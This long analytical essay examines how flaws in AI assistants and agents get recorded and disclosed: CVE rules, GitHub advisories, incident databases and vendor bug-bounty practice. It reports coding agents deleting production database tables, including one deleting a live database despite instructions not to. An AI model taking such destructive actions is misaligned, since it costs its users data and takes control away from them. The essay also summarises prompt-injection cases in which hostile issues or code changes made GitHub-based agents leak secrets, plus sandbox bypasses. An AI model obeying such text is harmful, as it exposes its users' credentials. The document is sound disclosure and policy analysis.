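Suppose a flaw in the clerk's assistant lets an attacker use a hostile invoice to make it leak the mailbox. A complete record of that flaw would include the product and the affected versions, or the affected dates for a hosted service. It would list the assistant's privileges and the data an attacker could reach. It would also include the cause, the fix, whether anyone had exploited the flaw, and who had checked. Another company could then work out how much damage the same flaw would do to it. Without the list of privileges, the company could not tell whether to expect a false summary or a fully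 leaked mailbox.

Most of these facts are public for EchoLeak, largely because Ravia's team described the attack in detail. When researchers don't publish such an account, customers have only the official record.

### What developers publish about their agents

A customer could look for a product's permissions, safeguards and test results before anyone finds a flaw. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for this information on 30 widely used agents. They chose 12 chat products with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent, 5 browser agents, such as Perplexity Comet, and 13 enterprise platforms, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio. They did not test the agents, but tried to fill in 45 fields for each one using only public sources and corrections from developers, with a cut-off date of 31 December 2025.

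Eight of the 45 fields cover safety topics such as guardrails, isolation, internal and outside testing, and known incidents. That makes 240 safety entries across the 30 agents, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of them (56%). Only about 8% of the other entries were blank.

| Type of agent | Safety entries | Blank | Share blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 104 | 69 | 66% |
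| Browser | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Chat | 96 | 42 | 44% |

For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer had published no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about outside testing. Tests of the underlying model alone did not count, which is strict but sensible because they leave out the agent's tools and permissions.

Staufer and colleagues list four products as having a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count may be too high. In a case study they count only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, and their entry for Claude Code cites the system card for a model, Claude Opus 4.5. That card includes a section on the misuse of agents.

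Eight agents in the index had known incidents or reported security concerns, which is a broad category. The incident listed for Claude Code is an espionage campaign in which attackers used the agent, not a flaw that exposed its users. The index also omits some of the products that researchers have attacked most. It excludes agents that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot, and covers Copilot Studio rather than Microsoft 365 Copilot.

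A blank entry does not prove that a safeguard is missing. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they found no public information and "None" only when they could confirm that something did not exist. A developer may test an agent thoroughly and keep the results private. HubSpot, for example, reports that an outside company ran a penetration test, a simulated attack, on its Breeze agents, but does not publish the methods or results. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the draft entries. Only 23% responded, and the researchers received substantive comments on four of the 30 agents. They also relied on documents in English and Mandarin, so they may have missed some in other languages.

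A completed entry does not prove that a safeguard works, either, as the leak from Copilot's supposedly isolated code interpreter showed. The index measures how much outsiders can learn about an agent, not how safe the agent is.

An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), covered 67 agents at the end of 2024. Five of them (7.5%) had public information on internal safety evaluations. A year later, five of the 30 agents in the newer edition (17%) had published internal results. This is weak evidence of progress, because the newer edition concentrated on prominent products, while 18 of the 67 earlier agents were academic projects. The newer figures are also almost a year old, and developers have since released new agents and system cards.

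### What a CVE record contains

Once a flaw is public, security teams usually look for its CVE record. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, require each record to name at least one product that is or may be affected and give the flaw's type or cause. Records should also list the fixed versions.

That is enough to identify a flaw but not to judge its importance. At a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), Ray Carney of the security company Tenable said that companies also need to know whether attackers are using a flaw and whether they can reach it in the company's own systems. Saeed Abbasi of Qualys, another security company, wanted records to show more clearly how several flaws combine into one attack. This would be especially helpful for assistants. In the case of EchoLeak, for example, a list of weakness types would not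 show how one failed safeguard exposed the next.

A CVE record also may not show that a language model was involved. The best clue is often the weakness type, because MITRE's catalogue has a category for software that builds prompts from input without making it safe. The vulnerability database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer security response centre, has a record in this category for the software platform GitLab. The record lists the affected versions and an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that found no exploitation, but both linked reports require permission to open. According to the category's guidance, also on CIRCL's site, some cases of indirect prompt injection and jailbreaking may belong in other categories, so a search for this one could miss them.

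It is easier to tell whether an AI system discovered a flaw, because CVE records can credit the finder. According to *SoK* (2026), a study of AI in vulnerability research, the number of records crediting a system based on a language model grew 8.8-fold per year between July 2025 and September 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received temporary authority to assign CVE identifiers to flaws that their models find in certain software. The number of AI-related CVE records can therefore rise because AI systems are finding more flaws, even if AI products have no more flaws than before.

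### What falls outside the CVE system

The CVE Program forbids the organisations that assign identifiers from refusing one solely because a product uses AI or runs in the cloud. The product's supplier usually gets the first chance to decide whether to assign one. In October 2025, a working group told the CVE Board (2025), which oversees the rules, that most AI security issues arise in applications of models and not in the models themselves. Such issues fit a system built around products, but two CVE rules exclude problems common in deployed assistants.

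Under one CVE rule, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection method should not normally count as a vulnerability. Exceptions include a method that is fundamentally ineffective or a specific flaw in how a developer implemented it. A moderation filter is an imperfect detection method, so a new jailbreak that gets past one would usually receive no CVE identifier, even if it worked on a product with millions of users.

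The other rule is that the result of changing a default setting should not count as a vulnerability if an authorised user made the change and its effect is well documented or commonly understood. Several such changes can together make an agent dangerous. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers who had turned off approval requests for their coding agents, on machines that also held credentials for production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents deleted tables from production systems. The tables were temporary and the company lost no production data, but no control would have stopped an agent from deleting an important table.

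Every component had worked as documented, so there was no faulty product to list and no patch to install. Salomon and colleagues, who work at a security company, anonymised the case and did not release the underlying records. The case shows that such a gap can exist, but not how common such gaps are.

### What GitHub's advisories show

GitHub has its own database of security advisories for open-source software. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched the advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 for terms such as the names of models and agent frameworks. They found 295 advisories affecting 133 packages.

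The researchers then read each package's documentation to check whether it was related to language models. For 84 packages, with 226 advisories, language models were the main purpose. Another 16, with 34 advisories, were general tools, such as databases, that developers often use alongside models. The remaining 33, with 35 advisories, had little or no connection to language models. About 12% of the advisories found were therefore false matches, and the search would also have missed any relevant advisory that did not use one of the search terms.

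The flaws were mostly ordinary weaknesses. Code injection was the most common, with 24 advisories, followed by command injection and the unsafe loading of stored data, with 22 each. The researchers found no new type of coding error specific to language models. When they collected the data, about a fifth of the flaws had no fix.

To learn more about how the flaws arose, two researchers independently labelled a random sample of 100 advisories from the first two groups of packages. They used a list of ten risks in language-model applications published by OWASP, a software security non-profit, and could give an advisory several labels. They labelled 44 advisories with supply-chain risks (such as compromised components), 20 with excessive agency (giving a model too much autonomy or too many permissions) and 18 with prompt injection. Because the sample is small, the true share for prompt injection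 could be anywhere from about 12% to 27%.

Prompt injection often occurred with other risks. In ten of the 18 cases, the system also gave the model too much power, and in ten it used the model's output unsafely. Seven cases had all three problems. GitHub's standard fields do not show such combinations, or even whether a model was involved. For example, one advisory for the library spacy-llm correctly lists the weakness as code injection, but that category does not show that the attack used a prompt template.

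Researchers therefore have to read the records one by one, as Ma and colleagues did for LiLCVE. A company with hundreds of software packages is unlikely to do the same.

Shifat and colleagues' finding that ordinary weaknesses dominate also depends on where they looked. An advisory describes a flaw in a particular package, and the standard categories mostly name errors in code. If a hosted assistant misuses a tool that works correctly, there may be no package to list or faulty code to classify. The study is good evidence that open-source AI software contains familiar coding errors, but it doesn't establish whether deployed systems also fail in new ways.

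### Advisories without a CVE

Even a published advisory may not reach the companies that use the software. *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* (Gooding, 2026) reports that the project behind OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, published more than 200 GitHub advisories in about three weeks as the agent became popular early in 2026. The security company VulnCheck listed 170 that had no CVE identifier and offered to evaluate them for one. MITRE objected that the procedure was for individual vulnerabilities, not for everything from one supplier, and VulnCheck accepted that a bulk request was probably the wrong format. One of OpenClaw's maintainers had already told VulnCheck that GitHub's advisories were enough for now.

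Most corporate vulnerability scanners look for CVE identifiers, so they may miss a flaw that has only a GitHub advisory. Alexandre Dulaunoy of CIRCL questioned whether the flaws needed CVE identifiers, since the advisories were already public and documented. Josh Bressers of the security company Anchore agreed that companies should use other identifiers too, but said that many still ignore anything without a CVE. Dulaunoy's argument holds for companies that check several databases, but the many that don't will probably miss the flaw.

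GitHub automatically warns projects about vulnerabilities in the software they use, but only if it has reviewed the advisory. Gooding cites a 2026 study of more than 288,000 GitHub advisories, of which GitHub had reviewed about 8%.

### What incident databases count

Incident databases are organised around harm rather than faulty software. The AI Incident Database, run by volunteers and researchers, collects reports of alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that groups news stories about AI incidents and about hazards, which could lead to harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor.

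Most of these entries do not concern security. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database also covers harms such as discrimination and misinformation. The two databases' totals are also not comparable, because they define incidents differently, and both sometimes include stories about a general pattern or a potential vulnerability. Counting news reports would be even less reliable, because one incident can have several reports. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites 5,499 reports for 1,366 incidents in the AI Incident Database, or about four per incident.

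Databases that depend on news or voluntary reports cannot include thefts that nobody has noticed, such as the breaches at three inference providers before Dragos found them. Their entries also tend to lack technical detail. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), they mostly contain high-level information, such as the sector and type of harm, while developers and the companies using a system can collect much fuller data about its failures.

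A newer collection, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), tries to record how agents fail. It combines reports from 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, vendor advisories and court records. Merging duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. The registry separates events in which somebody suffered a real consequence from those in which researchers only showed that an attack was possible.

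| How the event became known | Records | Real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in normal use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability reported to a vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

EchoLeak showed what an attacker could do, but nobody documented harm to a customer. Some failures involve no attacker. In July 2025, a coding agent on the development platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes. CVE records cover exploitable weaknesses, so an event like this has no obvious place among them.

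Across the registry, 38% of records involved real harm, but this percentage mostly reflects the mix of sources, not the chance that an agent will cause harm. More reports from vulnerability researchers would lower it without making any agent safer. The registry also cannot show how often agents work without trouble, because nobody reports those cases.

An agent's privileges are the hardest facts to recover. Kumar and colleagues could not establish the agent's tool access for any of the 487 records, and for 390 they could not tell from the sources whether a safeguard had worked. Their employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest they disclose. This could have influenced which cases they collected, but it would not explain why the public sources lack these details.

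### Whose flaws become visible

LiLCVE and the GitHub study both cover only open-source software, which is easier to study because outsiders can read the code, reproduce a flaw and see exactly what the fix changed. Outsiders can't see the code of a hosted product or most of what a fix changes.

A few active researchers can also shape the record. Kumar and colleagues analysed most closely the 336 cases in which an AI agent itself acted, and one independent research website was the first source for 75 of them. Real harm occurred in 24% of the 336 cases, but in 40% of those that remained after excluding the ten largest sources.

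News coverage also biases the record. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares incidents with the risks that companies disclose to US financial regulators. It warns that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. Regulatory filings do not correct this bias, because many AI developers are private companies that do not file them. The study had to leave OpenAI out of its sample for this reason, although it links OpenAI to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, Google's parent.

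Large vendors also attract more researchers and have more staff to handle and publish reports, so a long list of known flaws can be a sign of openness. Staufer and colleagues found the most extensive safety reporting at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, which also made four of the eight agents with known incidents or concerns. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, one of which lists the espionage campaign. Moonshot AI's agent had information in only one field and was not among the eight with known incidents or concerns. A customer who compared these two agents only by their known incidents would choose Moonshot's, even though the public knows far less about its safety.

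## Why do so few of these flaws get published?

Vendors sometimes confirm a serious flaw, reward the person who found it and change the product without publishing any notice. The security engineer Aonan Guan reported flaws in AI agents to Anthropic, Google and GitHub between October 2025 and February 2026, and all three companies responded this way.

The agents work inside GitHub, whose automation service, GitHub Actions, can start an agent when somebody files an issue report or proposes a code change. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks proposed changes for vulnerabilities, Google's Gemini CLI Action does routine coding tasks, and GitHub's Copilot Agent works on issues that a developer assigns to it. Each reads text that strangers can write, on a machine that holds some of the project's keys and access tokens. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable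 to Prompt Injection* reports that Guan, with help from the Johns Hopkins University researchers Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong, used such text to make the agents reveal these secrets through GitHub.

ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), a copy of Guan's own account, lists what an attacker could obtain: the keys that projects use to pay for Anthropic's and Google's models, several kinds of GitHub token, and any other secret available to the same job. The attacker could run up charges with a model key and do whatever a GitHub token permitted, which might include changing the project's code. The dates below come from BestHub's *Prompt Injection Threat*.

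| Agent | Guan's report | Bounty paid | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | 17 October 2025 | 25 November 2025 | $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | 29 October 2025 | 20 January 2026 | $1,337 |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | 8 February 2026 | 4 March 2026 | $500 |

Anthropic first rated its flaw 9.3 out of 10, the score Microsoft had given EchoLeak. It raised the rating to 9.4 after learning that an attacker could also take GitHub tokens. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, none of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE. Guan made the flaws public on 15 April 2026.

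Anthropic added security advice to the tool's documentation and said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". But users who had installed it in October had little reason to reread the documentation in November.

A project's settings can also pin an agent to a particular version. Developers often do this deliberately, because an update might break something or contain malicious code. The project then keeps that version's flaws until somebody updates it. Developers usually do so because a vulnerability scanner warns them, but scanners were unlikely to flag the flaws Guan found, which had no CVE identifiers. Maintainers who missed the news in April may still be running a vulnerable version.

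The high rating does not mean that every project was exposed. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* notes that GitHub by default withholds secrets from changes that outsiders propose from their own copies of a project. This limits the attack on Anthropic's tool, which arrived in a proposed change, but may not limit the one on Google's, which arrived in an issue. The attack on Copilot Agent worked only if a developer assigned the hostile issue to the agent. But only a project's maintainers could check whether their settings exposed it, and to do that they had to know about the flaw.

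### Which reports vendors accept

Many researchers would have found it harder than Guan did to report a flaw at all. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a study from the University of Edinburgh, examined the policies of 264 companies that build AI products. It found that 96 of them (36%) had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, not even an email address for security problems. Of the other 168, 48 mentioned AI-related flaws in their policies, which is 29% of the companies with a channel and 18% of all those studied.

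The researchers sorted the 264 vendors into three profiles.

| Profile | Vendors | Share of 264 | Treatment of AI flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | 17% | The vendor explains which ones it accepts, or offers a separate contact for them |
| Silent | 115 | 44% | The vendor takes vulnerability reports, but its own policy does not address AI flaws |
| Restrictive | 103 | 39% | The vendor has no channel (96) or refuses reports on AI (7) |

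Companies that make models did better than the rest. About half of them (48%) had policies that covered AI flaws or products, and only 8% had no channel for reporting flaws. A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI flaws may still accept reports of them. Cursor's policy did not mention them, for example, but the company has fixed prompt injection flaws in its editor.

Most policies don't mention any particular attack, so the figures for each one come from far fewer policies. Prompt injection was in scope in 10 of the 14 cases where a policy mentioned it (71%), and jailbreaks in 3 of 11 (27%). Hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, were in scope in 1 of 7 (14%). So at most 10 of the 264 vendors (about 4%) said explicitly that they accept reports of prompt injection.

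Vendors' policies were more likely to cover a flaw when they described it by its result. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data put it in scope, and all eight that mentioned authorisation failures included those too. A researcher who shows that an assistant leaked somebody else's files therefore has a better chance of having the report accepted than one who reports a successful jailbreak. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session".

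Accepting a report does not commit a vendor to publishing anything about it. The Edinburgh researchers place Anthropic and Google among the nine "active supporters", the most welcoming vendors in the sample. GitHub is one of eight that direct AI reports to a separate channel without rewards, though it paid Guan. The study measures how well vendors receive reports, and Guan's three cases show that this can be a poor guide to what vendors later tell customers.

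The researchers also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database and 260 academic papers. Vendors and academics concentrated on technical attacks, such as using a model's answers to copy it. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but policies put harmful output in scope in only 10 of the 22 cases where they mentioned it.

The policies also lagged behind incidents and research. About 70% of their references to AI dated from 2023 and 2024, compared with 45% of the incidents and 46% of the papers. In 2016, researchers published the first attack that copied a model, but no vendor explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay was much shorter for prompt injection.

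The mismatch in subject matter is weaker evidence than the delay, because a flaw that a vendor fixes quietly will probably never appear in the AI Incident Database. Security incidents may make up a small share of the database partly because vendors keep quiet about flaws, so the small share may not justify their silence.

### Fixes that customers never see

Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) explains that cloud companies used to disclose flaws in hosted services only when customers had to act, because they assumed customers needed no other information to stay safe. In June 2024, Microsoft announced that it would issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers had nothing to install.

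EchoLeak's CVE in 2025 was one such notice. Security Point Break (2026) reports that Microsoft published more throughout May 2026, including one for a flaw in its development service Azure DevOps that had the maximum CVSS score of 10.

Less severe flaws can still go unannounced. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarised a file without recording the access in the audit log, which organisations use to see who opened what. An employee about to join a competitor could have used this gap to read files unnoticed, and Korman found that accesses could also go unrecorded by accident.

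According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Microsoft first said the flaw would get no CVE because the fix would reach customers automatically. Korman pointed out that this contradicted Microsoft's own policy. Microsoft then said it had rated the flaw "important", one level below critical. It scheduled the full fix for 17 August and told Korman it had no plans to disclose the problem. heise online also reported in *AI assistant* that Microsoft had informed neither the affected customers nor the public.

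The fix prevented new gaps, but customers still had old logs that might be incomplete. A hospital that relies on the log to show who opened patient records would need to know this, as would a company using it as evidence in court. Under the CVE rules that Microsoft quoted in 2024, a vendor "should" assign an identifier if a flaw could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the vendor has to act or assess the risk. Korman's case meets the second condition, even if Microsoft was right about the severity. But this is only a recommendation, so Microsoft was free not to assign one.

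Vendors have a reason to set some threshold for publishing flaws. Microsoft acknowledges that not every customer wants to spend time on notices that require no action, and it lets customers filter them out. People who process vulnerability reports also said their workloads had increased sharply, in a poll recorded in the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July2026* (2026). These are better arguments against publishing every minor fix than against announcing a fault that affects customers' own records.

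### Products without a clear version

The CVE Program's record format requires a version, which suits software that customers install. A hosted assistant may change several times a week without a version number that customers can check. Microsoft handles this by tagging records for such products as covering services that run only on the vendor's servers, so the format makes publication awkward but does not prevent it.

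The format works less well for a weakness in a product's overall design. GitHub described the problem in Copilot Agent as a "previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was still exploring ways to restrict the exposure. A record could have named the product but not a version in which GitHub had removed the limitation.

Anthropic did not have this difficulty with Claude Code Security Review. The tool's code is public, and so is the change Anthropic made in response to Guan's report. Anthropic could have published an advisory telling users to install any version that included the change and warning them that the change blocked only one way of reaching the secrets.

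Vendors may also have been unsure whether prompt injection qualified for a CVE identifier. When the working group reported to the CVE Board in October 2025, it had only a draft playbook on when flaws in AI products, including prompt injection, should receive identifiers. Anthropic was handling Guan's first report at the time, and uncertainty about the rules may explain why it assigned no CVE. However, the company could have published an advisory without one.

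Users can also miss a CVE that affects them if it names a component they don't recognize. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes two flaws in the part of Claude Code that limits which internet addresses the coding agent can contact. In the first, a setting meant to block all outgoing traffic allowed all of it. Anthropic released a fix in November 2025 and assigned a CVE to the underlying library, but did not warn Claude Code users. Guan objected that the record named "a library most Claude Code users do not know exists".

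The second flaw let the agent contact addresses outside the user's permitted list. Guan reported it in April 2026 and complained that it had neither a CVE nor a mention in the release notes. Anthropic replied that its security team had already found the flaw and released a fix on 31 March, three days before Guan's report. Anthropic had good reason to treat the report as a duplicate, as it did, but users of older versions face the same risk regardless of who found the flaw first.

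### Attacks that work only sometimes

Engineers normally confirm a software flaw by repeating the steps in the report. This is harder with a model, which may follow a hostile instruction once and ignore it the next time. Five vendors in the Edinburgh study gave poor reproducibility as a reason for excluding AI flaws. Meta, for example, ruled out problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced".

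This requirement can lead a vendor to reject a real flaw. Suppose an attack works 5% of the time and an engineer tries it ten times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. After ten failures, the engineer would probably close the report, but an attacker could keep trying until the attack worked.

GitHub at first closed Guan's report on Copilot Agent, saying the issue was known and could not be reproduced. It did not say whether the model had behaved differently in its tests. Guan then examined the agent's software and showed that the filter GitHub had built to keep secrets from the agent's commands protected only part of the machine, and GitHub reopened the report.

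The gap in the filter was in ordinary code, which behaves the same way each time. Variation in the model's output is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a leak that also depends on a faulty safeguard, although it is a fair reason to hesitate over a jailbreak that worked once. An engineer can test the safeguard separately by assuming that the model has already followed the attacker's instructions.

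### Whose flaw is it?

A single assistant may combine one company's model with another's application and a customer's settings. The Edinburgh researchers point out that a flaw in an application may come from a model the application's developer does not control, and that outsiders may not know which model the application uses. Someone who finds a flaw may therefore report it to a company that cannot fix it.

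Reporting a flaw to several companies does not necessarily get it fixed. The Edinburgh study describes an earlier case in which researchers found that text with hidden characters could mislead various commercial language systems. The researchers received little response when they reported the problem, and most of the providers did not fix it at the time.

Anthropic made both the model and the tool in Guan's first case, so the only other party was the project that used them. Anthropic said it had not designed the tool to withstand prompt injection, which left the project's maintainers to decide whose contributions were safe to review. It had taken a similar position in its dispute with OX Security over the Model Context Protocol. Maintainers bear some responsibility because they control which contributions start the agent and which secrets the job receives. But they need to know the danger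 to choose safe settings, so their share of the responsibility is a reason for the vendor to warn them.

### Legal risk for researchers

Testing another company's service can break its terms of use or a law against unauthorised access. Some vendors reduce this risk with a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the vendor's rules. In the Edinburgh study, 67% of the 48 policies that mentioned AI contained such a clause, compared with 18% of the other 120. The remaining 96 vendors had no policy, so only about 54 of the 264 vendors, or one in five, offered this protection.

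Many policies were also vague about what the law required. Of those that did not mention AI, 36% asked researchers to obey the law, but only 9% named a specific law. One AI policy prohibited any action that could harm the company's language models, which a cautious researcher might read as a ban on realistic tests.

These figures show that protection is often missing, but not how many researchers stay silent for that reason, because nobody can count the reports that people decided not to make. Legal risk does little to explain why the public heard nothing official about Guan's findings, since all three companies accepted the reports and paid for them. Legal risk is more likely to matter at smaller vendors with no policy.

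### Does publication help attackers?

Microsoft (2010) made the traditional case for caution when it introduced its policy of coordinated disclosure. It argued that releasing details widely without coordinating with the vendor exposes customers to unnecessary risk. It made an exception for flaws that attackers were already using, where public advice on protection might be best.

Publishing a working prompt injection can be more dangerous than publishing other flaws, because the attack may be ordinary text that anyone can copy and reword. A fix may also leave similar attacks possible, so a published example could harm even projects that have updated. SecurityWeek reports that Guan thinks the attack on Anthropic's tool would still work in principle with different text, though Guan did not attempt a full bypass after the fix.

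However, a warning does not have to explain how to carry out the attack. An advisory for Claude Code Security Review could have named the affected versions, the secrets at risk and the settings to check. Although this would have given attackers a hint, maintainers would have had a reason to update.

Keeping a flaw quiet does little to protect users when the code is public. Anthropic's fix for the second Claude Code flaw appeared in a public repository on 27 March 2026, four days before the release that contained it. An attacker who followed the repository could have learned of the flaw before users had a repaired version. Users who read only the release notes would not have learned of it even after the release.

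### Bargury's case against reporting every injection

Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, argued in April 2025 that the usual process of private reporting is wrong for prompt injection. His essay *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* starts from the premise that vendors cannot fix prompt injection. If a vendor blocks one hostile text, researchers will find another, often on the same day, so announcing a fix gives customers a false sense of safety.

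Bargury sees the main issue as how much risk a vendor accepts to give an agent more power. A successful injection shows customers the consequences of that choice, which they need to see to decide whether to accept it. Vendors can also make risky choices by mistake, so Bargury still wants disclosures about an agent's architecture, meaning how it combines data, tools and permissions. But Bargury thinks individual prompts should be treated like malware, which security companies share openly and do not report to Microsoft or Apple as a new flaw in the operating system.

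Guan's findings support much of this. The same type of attack worked on agents from three companies. Microsoft's threat researchers found that another Anthropic product, Claude Code GitHub Action, could expose secrets when an agent processed untrusted content. The fixes barely changed the underlying designs. Google added instructions to its agent's prompt but did not change its tools, and Anthropic blocked a single command. Guan agrees with Bargury that the injection itself "is not a bug", because these agents have to read what outsiders write.

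But the products also had specific weaknesses that their vendors could correct. Anthropic's agent needed only to read code and comment on it, but it could also run commands on a machine that held secrets. Guan recommends least privilege. A vendor can make that change in a particular version and describe it in an advisory, even if the model remains as easy to mislead. Bargury's exception for architecture therefore covers Guan's case, and vendors can't use his argument to justify publishing nothing.

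The comparison with malware is less convincing. When a security company shares the digital fingerprint of a malicious file, others can block exact copies of that file. Sharing a hostile prompt protects fewer people because an attacker can easily reword it. It also gives criminals a working attack until the vendor limits the damage. Private reporting gave Microsoft time to fix EchoLeak before a detailed account was published.

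The argument also doesn't apply to the two flaws in Claude Code's network limits. Both were errors in ordinary code, and Anthropic fixed them, so the difficulty of fixing prompt injection cannot explain why the second received no CVE or release note.

Open discussion by researchers also does not fully replace official notices. Bargury had found and disclosed the gap in Copilot's audit log about a year before Korman did, and had described it in a public talk, but Microsoft had not fixed it. Korman, who worked with these logs professionally, did not know about the earlier finding when reporting the same problem.

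## What would make the record more complete?

In ordinary software, a routine called coordinated vulnerability disclosure turns a private report into a public notice. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that security specialists developed it over about three decades. The paper cites earlier research in which disclosure by outsiders made companies release fixes much faster.

### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

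Details differ between companies, but a typical case runs as follows:

1. The finder sends the vendor a private report, with enough evidence for an engineer to reproduce the flaw.
2. The vendor confirms the flaw and judges how serious it is.
3. Both sides keep quiet for an agreed period, the embargo, while the vendor prepares a fix.
4. If the flaw affects several vendors, or the vendor does not answer, a coordinator can contact the companies and arrange a common date. The best known is CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University.
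5. The vendor, or another organisation with the authority to do so, reserves a CVE identifier.
6. On the agreed date, the vendor publishes the fix, an advisory and the CVE record, and the finder may publish a fuller account.
7. Customers' scanners pick up the identifier, and administrators install the fix.

The CVE Program lists most of these elements as common in disclosure policies but requires no particular policy. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, which the US agency CISA wrote with the NSA and partners in Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, addresses online services as well as software makers.

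EchoLeak went through nearly the whole disclosure process, from a private report in January 2025 to publication in June. Guan's reports on the three GitHub agents did not get past the third step because the vendors never published a notice.

### What AI products need in addition

To give enough evidence of an attack that works only sometimes, the finder has to report the number of attempts and successes as well as the steps. The vendor also needs to know which model answered and through which product. Longpre and colleagues point out that people can use Anthropic's Claude on its website, through an API or inside another company's product, such as Cursor, but most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name.

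Hosted products lack a clear version number, and outsiders can no longer repeat an attack once the vendor has changed the service. A vulnerability notice for a hosted product should therefore say when the flaw existed, so that customers can check their own logs for that period. The CVE rules already accept dates as a way to identify an affected product.

AI products also need the coordinator more often, because one attack may work on competing products, as GhostApproval did on six coding assistants. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors, even when those competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness.

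Some AI flaws may need a different process. Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues at the software company Red Hat (2024), in *Building Trust*, separate security vulnerabilities from safety hazards, such as biased or offensive answers. A vulnerability is present from the moment somebody builds it into the software, but the seriousness of a hazard can change with a society's expectations, and people within that society may disagree about it. They therefore want a parallel process for hazards, with its own experts. A leaked mailbox fits the existing process well, but prompt injection in general could belong in either process, since the same attack can produce a leak or a toxic answer.

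### The 2025 call for outside disclosure

In 2025, Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed a system for people outside AI companies to report flaws, in a paper titled *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* traces the idea to a 2024 workshop on outside evaluation of AI. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) describes the three parts of the proposal:

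- **A standard report form**, with rules of conduct for finders, such as protecting users' privacy.
- **Safe harbours** for research in good faith, covering account bans as well as lawsuits, since a ban can end a test just as effectively.
- **A Disclosure Coordination Center**, which would keep a public list of known flaws and of what developers had done about them.

Johnson, in *Responsible AI Regulation Supporting Independent Researchers*, says the paper urges governments to prioritise AI systems evaluated by outsiders when deciding which to buy. HackerOne, which runs disclosure programmes for companies and would gain business from the idea, supported it.

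Safe harbours would help researchers who now stay silent because they fear the consequences, but would not help in cases like Guan's. The center would deal with silent vendors more directly, because it could list vulnerabilities publicly even if vendors chose not to. The center is also the hardest part to build, since somebody would have to pay for it, check the reports and decide when to publish each one.

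### What FLARE-AI does

FLARE-AI, short for "Flaw Reporting for AI", is an open-source website that grew out of the proposal. Longpre and colleagues first surveyed 12 existing reporting systems, run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports. The table compares six of the 12 with FLARE-AI. Its last column shows how many kinds of information each form covers, such as the system affected or the severity.

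| Form | Accepts reports on | Required fields | All fields | Kinds of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (through HackerOne) | Its own systems | 5 | 9–20 | 10 |
| Google | Its own systems | 8–9 | 10–12 | 12 |
| OpenAI (through Bugcrowd) | Its own systems | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| CERT/CC | Any system | 13 | 23–29 | 13 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any system | 15 | 53 | 19 |
| AI Incident Database | Any system | 7 | 19 | 9 |
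| FLARE-AI | Any system | 6 | 17–30 | 22 |

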